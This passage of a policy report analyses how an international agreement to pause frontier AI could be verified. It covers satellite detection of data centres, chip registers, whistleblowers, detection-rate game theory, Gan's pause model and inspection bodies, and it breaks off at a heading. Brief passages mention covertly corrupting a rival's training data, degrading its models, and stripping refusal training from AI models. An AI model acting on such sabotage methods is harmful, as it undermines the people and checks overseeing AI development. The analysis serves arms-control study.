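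| Financial intelligence | Large purchases | Nothing if the payments pass through foreign banks | Shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | The number and use of chips | Entry | Hidden hardware, altered logs |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes | Entry | A secret factory |
| Inspections of AI developers | Code, training records, staff accounts | Entry and interviews | Moving the work to another organisation |
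| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Chips with trackers | False locations |
| Reports from the chip | Forbidden uses | Chips with special software | Altered software |

The first five can work even if a state refuses all cooperation, and governments already use most of them for other purposes. The last two don't cover the millions of older chips that lack the features, unless someone retrofits them.

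An agreement can also make the first five methods work better. The parties could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the missile treaties required, and could share electricity records. Scher and colleagues think governments would hand over electricity data more readily than most other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

### What public images already show

Epoch AI's database of data centres is the best public test of how many an outsider can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that the share had risen to an estimated 46% by 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The database now covers 99 sites.

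Analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database. They then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When a newspaper reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, they searched one county there and found buildings that looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

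Analysts can also estimate how much power a site uses from its cooling equipment. At a Google data centre in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They expect a typical estimate of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Errors can be larger, as when they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. The method is harder to use on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

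The method also works in China, where fewer documents are public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to the first working building in June 2025. Analysts took parked cars, water vapour, and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images as signs that buildings were running. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and 170 megawatts of electricity for its computers.

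A data centre filled with Huawei's current chips needs an estimated 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States, come to 0.84 kilowatts. If these estimates are right, a secret site using the Huawei chips would need two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity, which would make it easier to notice.

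The 46% is a poor guide to how many hidden sites an intelligence agency would find. Epoch AI concentrates on large and recent data centres, so a government with better satellites and more analysts could surely find more. But most owners of these 99 sites were not trying to hide them. Huawei, for example, held an official ceremony to open construction at Horinger.

### Electricity, money and missing chips

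A data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records can therefore narrow the search, but they cannot show whether a site is used for AI, because aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a data centre. A site with its own generators may not appear in utility records at all.

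Customs and bank records could show that a country has bought more chips than its declared sites can hold. Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities, and Wasil and colleagues describe an American case where one report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. But customs records don't cover chips a country makes for itself, and Chinese factories already supply a large share of China's market.

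The chip register offers a different kind of evidence, because the number of chips unaccounted for limits how much could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if inspectors also check that the known owners still have their chips, since a government could order a company to hand over 100,000 chips and report them as scrap.

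A million H100-equivalents is still a lot of computing power. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant cites a similar median estimate of 1.5 million for a secret project in the Plan A scenario. Another points out that this figure does not yet account for the chance that someone finds the project.

### Informers, interviews and spies

People are the other main source. Baker and colleagues propose three ways of learning from them, and each needs something different from the suspected state:

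- A whistleblower programme works best if the state lets employees see what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. Otherwise the employer could simply stop them from making contact.
- Interviews need the state's consent and an agreed list of narrow questions, so that inspectors do not learn trade secrets. People who are hiding something may contradict one another.
- National intelligence agencies can recruit informers and intercept messages without consent. Other countries cannot easily check what they report.

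Inspectors could start using these methods quickly because they require no new hardware. They also make technical cheating riskier, since somebody has to alter the chips or falsify the logs. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with building OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built the data centres and supplied the parts.

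If each of 500 people had an independent 0.5% chance of revealing a hidden project in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 92%. With 50 people, it would be 22%. In practice, these chances would not be independent. A government would also choose loyal staff, watch them and punish anyone who talked, which could make each person's chance much smaller. The Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme was very large and still ran through the 1970s and 1980s.

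Rewards could make people more willing to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and it awarded $83 million in one case against the bank Merrill Lynch. But the law protected those informants, whereas an engineer in a secret state project might face prison for talking to a foreign inspector, so money alone may not be enough.

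AI could reduce the number of people who know about a hidden project. If models do most of the programming and research, the project might need only a few managers and the staff who maintain the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI models that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheat could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the plan.

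### From 100,000 chips to 1,000

Size changes which of these signs remain. The table uses 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| | One site with 100,000 chips | One site with 1,000 chips | 100 linked sites with 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 140 MW | 1.4 MW | 1.4 MW each, 140 MW in total |
| Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 8 years | 29 days, plus delays from linking |
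| Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 29 days | Hours |
| Visible from above | Substation, generators, rows of cooling units | Cooling units like those of a supermarket | Little at any one site |
| Other signs | Huge chip orders, builders, many staff | A chip order of about $30 million | Huge chip orders, data links, many staff |

Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a data centre with 100,000 chips would be difficult but not impossible. Its owner could put it underground or beneath the sea, but would then need specialised contractors, who would be additional witnesses.

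Satellites can still pick out a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. A building of 2,000 square metres with a large array of cooling towers is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

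A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least this large, so even a complete list would be too long to inspect quickly. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Inspectors would probably find sites of either size only through a purchase record or an informer.

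A state could make a large project harder to find by splitting it across many small, linked sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and think that a determined state would accept such a split even if it made training 30% more expensive. Each site would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes. The possibility of such a split is one reason they would rather track chips than search for data centres. A search would also waste effort, since computing other than AI accounted for more than 80% of data centres' power use in 2024.

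Splitting a secret project across many sites makes it safer from discovery only if each site is much harder to find than a single large one. If a rival has a 5% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. That discovery could then lead investigators to the other sites through a shared supplier or data link.

### Too big to hide or too small to see?

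Astral Codex Ten argues that most AI chips would be easy to find because they sit in data centres that use power plants' worth of electricity. Others fear that better training methods will soon make a forbidden project too small to notice. How easy a project is to find may therefore depend on its size and the year it takes place.

The next table shows how long it would be before a model that needs a given amount of training compute today could be trained in 100 days at a smaller site. Each cell gives the time if the compute needed falls threefold a year, then the time if it falls 16-fold.

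| Training needed today | Chips needed today | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 3.1 years; 1.2 years | 5.2 years; 2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 1 year; 5 months | 3.1 years; 15 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | Already enough | 1 year; 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | Already enough | Already enough |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that would cap training at fixed levels of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could help enforce the 10²⁷ limit for one to three years, but they would be little help with the lower two even now. A cheat could shorten that period by training for longer on fewer chips, since 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days.

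Human sources may remain useful when a project uses too few chips for satellites to detect it, because using fewer chips does not reduce the number of researchers it needs. That advantage lasts until AI can do most of the researchers' work.

The rates in the table come from years of open competition. An agreement that slowed research would probably also slow the fall in the compute a project needs, giving inspectors more time. That fall also matters less if the danger is that a hidden project overtakes everyone else, as Plan A assumes.

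If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only need to search for hidden chips made before the agreement. That stock cannot grow, but better training methods make it more useful. If those methods become three times as efficient each year, 100,000 hidden chips could, after five years, train a model that would take about 24 million of the same chips today.

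## How fast must cheating be caught for an agreement to hold?

Verification deters cheating only if the other side detects a violation in time to respond. Finding a hidden data centre achieves little if its owner has already trained the forbidden model and copied the weights elsewhere. Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on the START treaty that distinguished collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Each step takes time, which the cheating side can use to get further ahead.

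### The chance of catching a cheat in time

Suppose a state gains g from a breach that nobody discovers in time. If the others do discover it and respond, the state ends up worse off by L than if it had complied. With a chance q of timely discovery, cheating is worth on average

(1 − q) × g − q × L

so it stops paying when

q > g ÷ (g + L)

If the gain g is 1 and the loss L is 3, the chance of timely discovery has to exceed 25%. If the gain grows to 9 and the loss stays at 3, it has to exceed 75%. The 18% threshold in the earlier prisoner's dilemma comes from the same formula, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 9.

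The time in which a discovery still helps is the response window. If inspectors discover cheating at a constant rate of m per month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is

q = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Reaching 25% requires m × w to be about 0.29. A 12-month window therefore needs a rate of 0.024 a month, at which inspectors would take an average of 42 months to discover a project. A six-month window needs twice that rate, 0.048. In practice the rate varies, since projects are probably easiest to notice while their owners are buying chips and building.

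A state may cheat even when the odds are against it, because it misjudges them or wants the prize more than its rivals realise. If the chance of detection is at the 25% threshold, the state would succeed three times in four. Reducing its chance of success within 12 months to 10% would take a detection rate of 0.19 a month, eight times the rate at the threshold.

### Iran's breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it stopped complying. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's at two or three months, and they wanted the deal to extend it to at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67% (about 203 kg of uranium).

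The SWU formula shows roughly how these limits produced a breakout time of a year. Making that stock takes about 940 of the 5,370 SWU needed for a significant quantity, leaving 4,430. Iran's centrifuges each managed about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would have taken nearly 12 months. The calculation omits the time needed to rearrange the machines, which would have slowed Iran down, and the spare machines in storage, which could have sped it up.

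Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. If they suspected an undeclared site, the deal allowed at most 24 days to settle a dispute over access. That would have left about eleven months for diplomacy, sanctions or an attack, unless the secret work had started long before anyone suspected it.

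The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. By 2024, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks, less than the usual month between the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on highly enriched uranium. Building the weapon itself would have taken longer, but the workshops for that work are harder to find than an enrichment plant.

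While Iran kept to the limits on centrifuges and uranium, its breakout time stayed roughly the same. If an AI agreement stopped development but let both sides keep adding chips, their breakout times would shrink.

### Gan's model of a pause

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumes work, it has less left to copy as the gap closes, so catching the halted leader takes longer than six months. If research runs at a constant speed,

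catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 3.9, copying provides about 80% of the follower's progress at first, and the catch-up time is 6 × 4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9, or about 12 months.

In the full model, compute also grows during the pause, so a secret project that starts later takes less time to catch up. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so capacity doubles every year.

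He then works out whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if neither side gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A government's payoffs are therefore:

- 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause
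- 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond
- 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

A country that cheats on a pause gains 0.7 if the other side doesn't discover it in time. If the other side does discover it in time and restarts, both end up racing and the cheat loses 1.5. Deterring cheating therefore requires a chance of timely discovery of at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. If the window for discovery is w months, that means a discovery rate of 0.383 ÷ w a month. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the discovery rate. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month. That rate is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

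| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause was scheduled to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start.

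The falling catch-up time also means that a fixed deadline for detection eventually becomes too long. Suppose inspectors promise to detect any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

### What the dates depend on

These dates come from an illustrative calibration and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Several assumptions drive them:

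- The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. With a follower that has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months, the agreement could not start at the basic monitoring cost.
- Compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.
- Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. If the leader expected 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and cooperation would end in month 2.9.
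- Overtaking the halted leader is decisive. Yet in this calibration, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.
- The leader's own secret advance always takes 12 months to become decisive. If that time also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end in month 12.4.
- Discoveries are always true and public, and monitoring costs only money. The model leaves out false alarms and the military risk of letting inspectors in.

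The conclusion that a growing stock of chips shortens the window is more reliable than any of the dates. In this model, the window would stop shrinking if the agreement froze both sides' compute, but better training methods could still shorten it in practice.

Other terms could help. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, though the public research in Plan A would work against this. A quick response matters even more. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme, cooperation would end in month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needed two months, in month 10.9. If both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research, a pause would be safer and therefore worth more, and cooperation could last until month 25.5. A treaty could also tighten its detection deadline over time or schedule an earlier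 restart. Plan A's second pause is meant to last five years, so it would probably need several of these terms.

### When AI does the research

A secret project could catch up much faster if AI did most of its research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. They point out that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

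AI was still far from this in late 2026, but it was improving quickly. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

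METR's assessment of Anthropic is more relevant to the response window than success on separate tasks, which does not show how much faster the whole company advances. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests were analysed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

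Gan's simpler formula gives a rough idea of the effect on the window. If copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

If the catch-up time is 12 months and u is 3.9, δ is about 13%. Speeding up the follower's own research lowers u proportionally.

| Speed of the follower's own research | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 12 months |
| Twice as fast | 8.2 months |
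| Ten times as fast | 2.5 months |

In the model, inspectors would need a discovery rate of 0.15 a month to deter cheating when there are 2.5 months to respond. That is nearly three times the highest rate either government would pay for.

In the full model, better AI already speeds up research, but the pause begins when AI can only just automate machine learning engineering. If the pause began later, a side that cheated would have more capable AI doing its research from the first day. The other side could use similar AI to speed up its response, but only after discovering the breach. Both sides would therefore be safer if they paused before AI could do most of the research, or if inspectors could check how much computing power each side used for AI research.

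### Restarting, sanctions and chips

The simplest response to a breach is to restart development. It needs no permission from other countries, and it removes the advantage the cheat hoped to gain. In Gan's example, the threat to restart is credible because the betrayed government values racing at 1.0 and waiting at only 0.6.

But the more dangerous a race is, the less credible the threat to restart it becomes. If racing carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, as it does in the scenario behind the model, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work again, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. The governments with the most reason to want a pause may therefore need some other penalty for cheating.

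Economic sanctions would avoid a race, but they work slowly. The 2015 Iran deal let a participating state restore UN sanctions in about a month, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Britain, France and Germany used this power in August 2025, six years after Iran began exceeding the limits and two months after the bombing of its nuclear sites. They waited partly because they had hoped to revive the deal. Governments would hesitate even longer to impose heavy sanctions on the United States or China, since their economies depend much more on those countries than on Iran.

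Cutting off chips would hurt an AI project more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a ban on future shipments as one penalty for smuggling. Suppose a country relied on imports to double its compute every six months. A year after a ban, it would have a quarter of the compute it had planned and, by the square-root rule in Gan's model, half the research capacity. By then, a secret project with a 12-month window might have finished. A ban would also hurt China more than the United States, because China depends on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment more than the United States depends on Chinese ones. The penalty would weaken as China made more of its own chips and equipment.

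Chips that needed regular approval to keep working would allow a much faster cut-off. To prevent abuse of this power, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but this could delay the response or let the cheat's allies block it.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project themselves before it succeeded, instead of waiting for a treaty to work. Because every state would expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

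The rivals would begin with spying. They could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or quietly make the model worse. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They argue that a large project cannot easily protect itself, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and staff could still betray the project.

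States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The attacks on Iran destroyed centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This weakens their claim that superpowers will not accept a rival's dangerous project, though a single Chinese bomb threatened American power much less than superintelligence might.

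A state that relied on sabotage would still need verification, because it would have to know what to attack and when. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would help inspectors, since a state could open its data centres to show that they were harmless and not worth attacking. But inspectors' reports would also help an attacker choose targets, so a state that fears sabotage would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

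The main objection is that attacks could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warn that it risks military escalation. If projects were well protected against spies and hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by agreeing in advance which attacks would follow which provocations, and by building large data centres far from cities. Neither measure guarantees that the victim would stop at the same point as the attacker. Force can also destroy the means of checking what remains, as in Iran, where inspectors lost track of enriched uranium after the bombing of June 2025.

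### Acting on uncertain evidence

Every response is harder to justify when the evidence is ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues consider covert sabotage attractive partly because training runs are unpredictable and a failure may look like an ordinary bug. But a government whose training run fails by accident may also blame a rival and retaliate.

False alarms could cause the same trouble even without sabotage. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating in any given year, and monitoring has a 90% chance of raising the alarm if the rival is cheating and a 10% chance if it is not. Over 1,000 years, there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about a third of the time.

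If governments respond to every alarm with the full penalty, honest states suffer too, which makes compliance less attractive. With a chance f of a false alarm for a state that complies, the condition for deterrence becomes

q > (g + f × L) ÷ (g + L)

If a state gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 3 if caught in time, a 10% chance of a false alarm raises the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating from 25% to 32.5%.

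Governments could avoid punishing honest states by inspecting the suspected site first, but an investigation uses up part of the response window. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, a delay that would be far too long for a 12-month window. The parties could instead agree in advance that an unexplained alarm gives inspectors access within days, and that a refusal lets the other side prepare to restart AI development. They would have to reserve irreversible responses for stronger evidence, even though waiting for it might let a cheating state finish.

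## Who would inspect, and what would they be allowed to see?

Access within days is of little use unless trained inspectors are ready and both sides have agreed where they may look. Arms control treaties have organised inspections in three ways. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the job to the IAEA, which already existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to do it.

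| | INF Treaty | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The rival's own inspectors | Agency staff | About 100 inspectors employed by the organisation |
| Who decides disputes | Both governments, by agreement | A board of 35 states, which can go to the UN Security Council | An executive council of 41 states |
| Who pays | Each government, for its own inspectors | Member states | Member states |
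| Routine access | Declared missile sites and the gates of one factory in each country | Declared nuclear material and plants | Declared weapons stores and chemical plants |
| Access on suspicion | None outside declared sites | Almost anywhere, in states that accept the Additional Protocol | Anywhere, at 12 hours' notice |

Having rivals inspect each other requires the smallest organisation. The United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, which trained American inspectors and escorted Soviet ones (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). But no higher authority can settle disputes between the two parties. Disputes under the START treaties went to a joint commission that met in private and could act only by consensus, so either side could block it by not attending. By January 2023, New START's commission had not met for more than a year.

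A finding by the IAEA is harder to dismiss than a rival's propaganda. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on its board, and the member states elect the other 22 for two years. A similar rule for AI could guarantee seats for the United States and China, but a majority could still find against either of them, so both might insist on a veto.

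The OPCW formally has the strongest right of entry. Any of its 193 members can request a challenge inspection of another member, which may not refuse it. No member has ever requested one, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments do not request such inspections when a great power backs the violator, as Russia backed Syria. They want an AI treaty to trigger inspections automatically when data on computing show an anomaly, so that no government has to make an accusation. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly, and false alarms would send inspectors to honest sites.

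### What the treaty database shows

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, held at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In treaties between two parties, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation did it 47% of the time. Organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as rivals did. An agreement between only Washington and Beijing would therefore probably follow the INF model. These figures show what governments chose but don't measure how well those choices worked.

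*Trust but Quantify*, a companion study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether governments verify more strictly when the weapons are more dangerous. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access count most, with a weight of 2 each. The number of stages of a weapon's life that the checks cover has a weight of 1.5, as does whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means count least.

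| Agreement | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Limits long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | Limits long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Bans intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran deal | Limits Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Permits surveillance flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons | 18.8 |
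| Antarctic Treaty | Bans military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Bans nuclear weapons on the sea floor | 13.8 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The Iran deal fits this poorly, because only Iran had to open its nuclear sites. The team also set the weights by its own judgement, though users can change them in its online tool. None of the four top-scoring agreements still operates, so strict inspection rules evidently do not stop governments from leaving.

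For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and automatic triggers more readily than deep access to systems and training data. But they consider depth of access one of the two most important features when a party is likely to cheat.

### How the IAEA cross-checks what it hears

Inspectors' visits are only part of the evidence behind an IAEA finding. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare three kinds of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, research papers and tips from other governments. The analysts reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Software gathers new material for the third category twice a day, tags it by country and facility, and ranks it by relevance. Each analyst spends between five minutes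 and an hour a day checking the entries for a few countries.

The same method might work for AI. Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips and inspectors count 20,000 in its data centre, but the manufacturer's records show that it delivered 26,000 to the company. Because the declaration matches the count, inspectors would learn that 6,000 chips are missing only by checking those records.

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of AI news, papers and chip shipments as the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Epoch AI's list of data centres already covers part of this. Voluntary reports by companies rank second. A complete inventory of each data centre's hardware is the least feasible, because it would require an authority with the power to demand it. But inspectors would need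 this inventory most, so that they could compare the other information with it.

### Private owners and scarce inspectors

Private companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments owned the missiles that INF inspectors counted. An AI treaty between governments would therefore send foreign officials into firms that never signed it. The OPCW offers the closest precedent because it inspects private chemical plants, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on it partly for that reason. Commercial secrets can still block an agreement. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

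Many of the people best qualified to inspect a frontier AI laboratory work for one. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to compete, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic paid for compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Independence is harder to secure, because inspectors who hope to return to a laboratory may hesitate to accuse it. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits its staff to seven years. Under the same rule, AI inspectors would also return to industry with knowledge of competitors' work.

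The inspectors' rules would also need frequent revision. The chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI's abilities change every 6 to 24 months. A treaty could set the aims and let a technical committee update the methods. But a new method may let inspectors see more than before, and governments are unlikely to let technicians decide whether to allow that.

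### When openness is the danger

Arms races are expensive, and a state can prove its restraint by letting its rival inspect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments seldom do this because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. A deal must therefore give inspectors enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that their government can exploit what they learn. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach a deal.

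In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which they can use to reward compliance with the deal. G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying.

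With invented values of 5% for λ, 4 for S, 20 for G and 0.2 for k, the state complies if τ is at least 16%. Inspectors who would detect cheating 20% of the time are therefore enough, but spies who would detect it 5% of the time are not. If those inspectors also learn things that would make an attack on the state easier, avoiding conflict saves less, so S might fall to 2.5. The necessary chance of detection would then rise to 28%, which is more than the inspectors provide. More intrusive inspection might reach 28%, but it could also lower S further.

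Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never gave enough reassurance, which contributed to the war of 2003.
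- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying.
- In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where they thought inspection would reveal little else.

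The monitors at Votkinsk fit this account, since they never went inside the factory. Some of these cases may have other explanations, such as mistrust of Germany's or Iraq's intentions, but Coe and Vaynman's argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. Iraq, for example, had given up its weapons and still kept inspectors out.

Inspecting AI could also spread the ability that the agreement is meant to limit. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code may learn enough to reproduce that ability, whereas counting covered warheads doesn't teach anyone to build one. AI has both civilian and military uses, and an inspector of an AI company would see both. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

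### Whole-lab inspection

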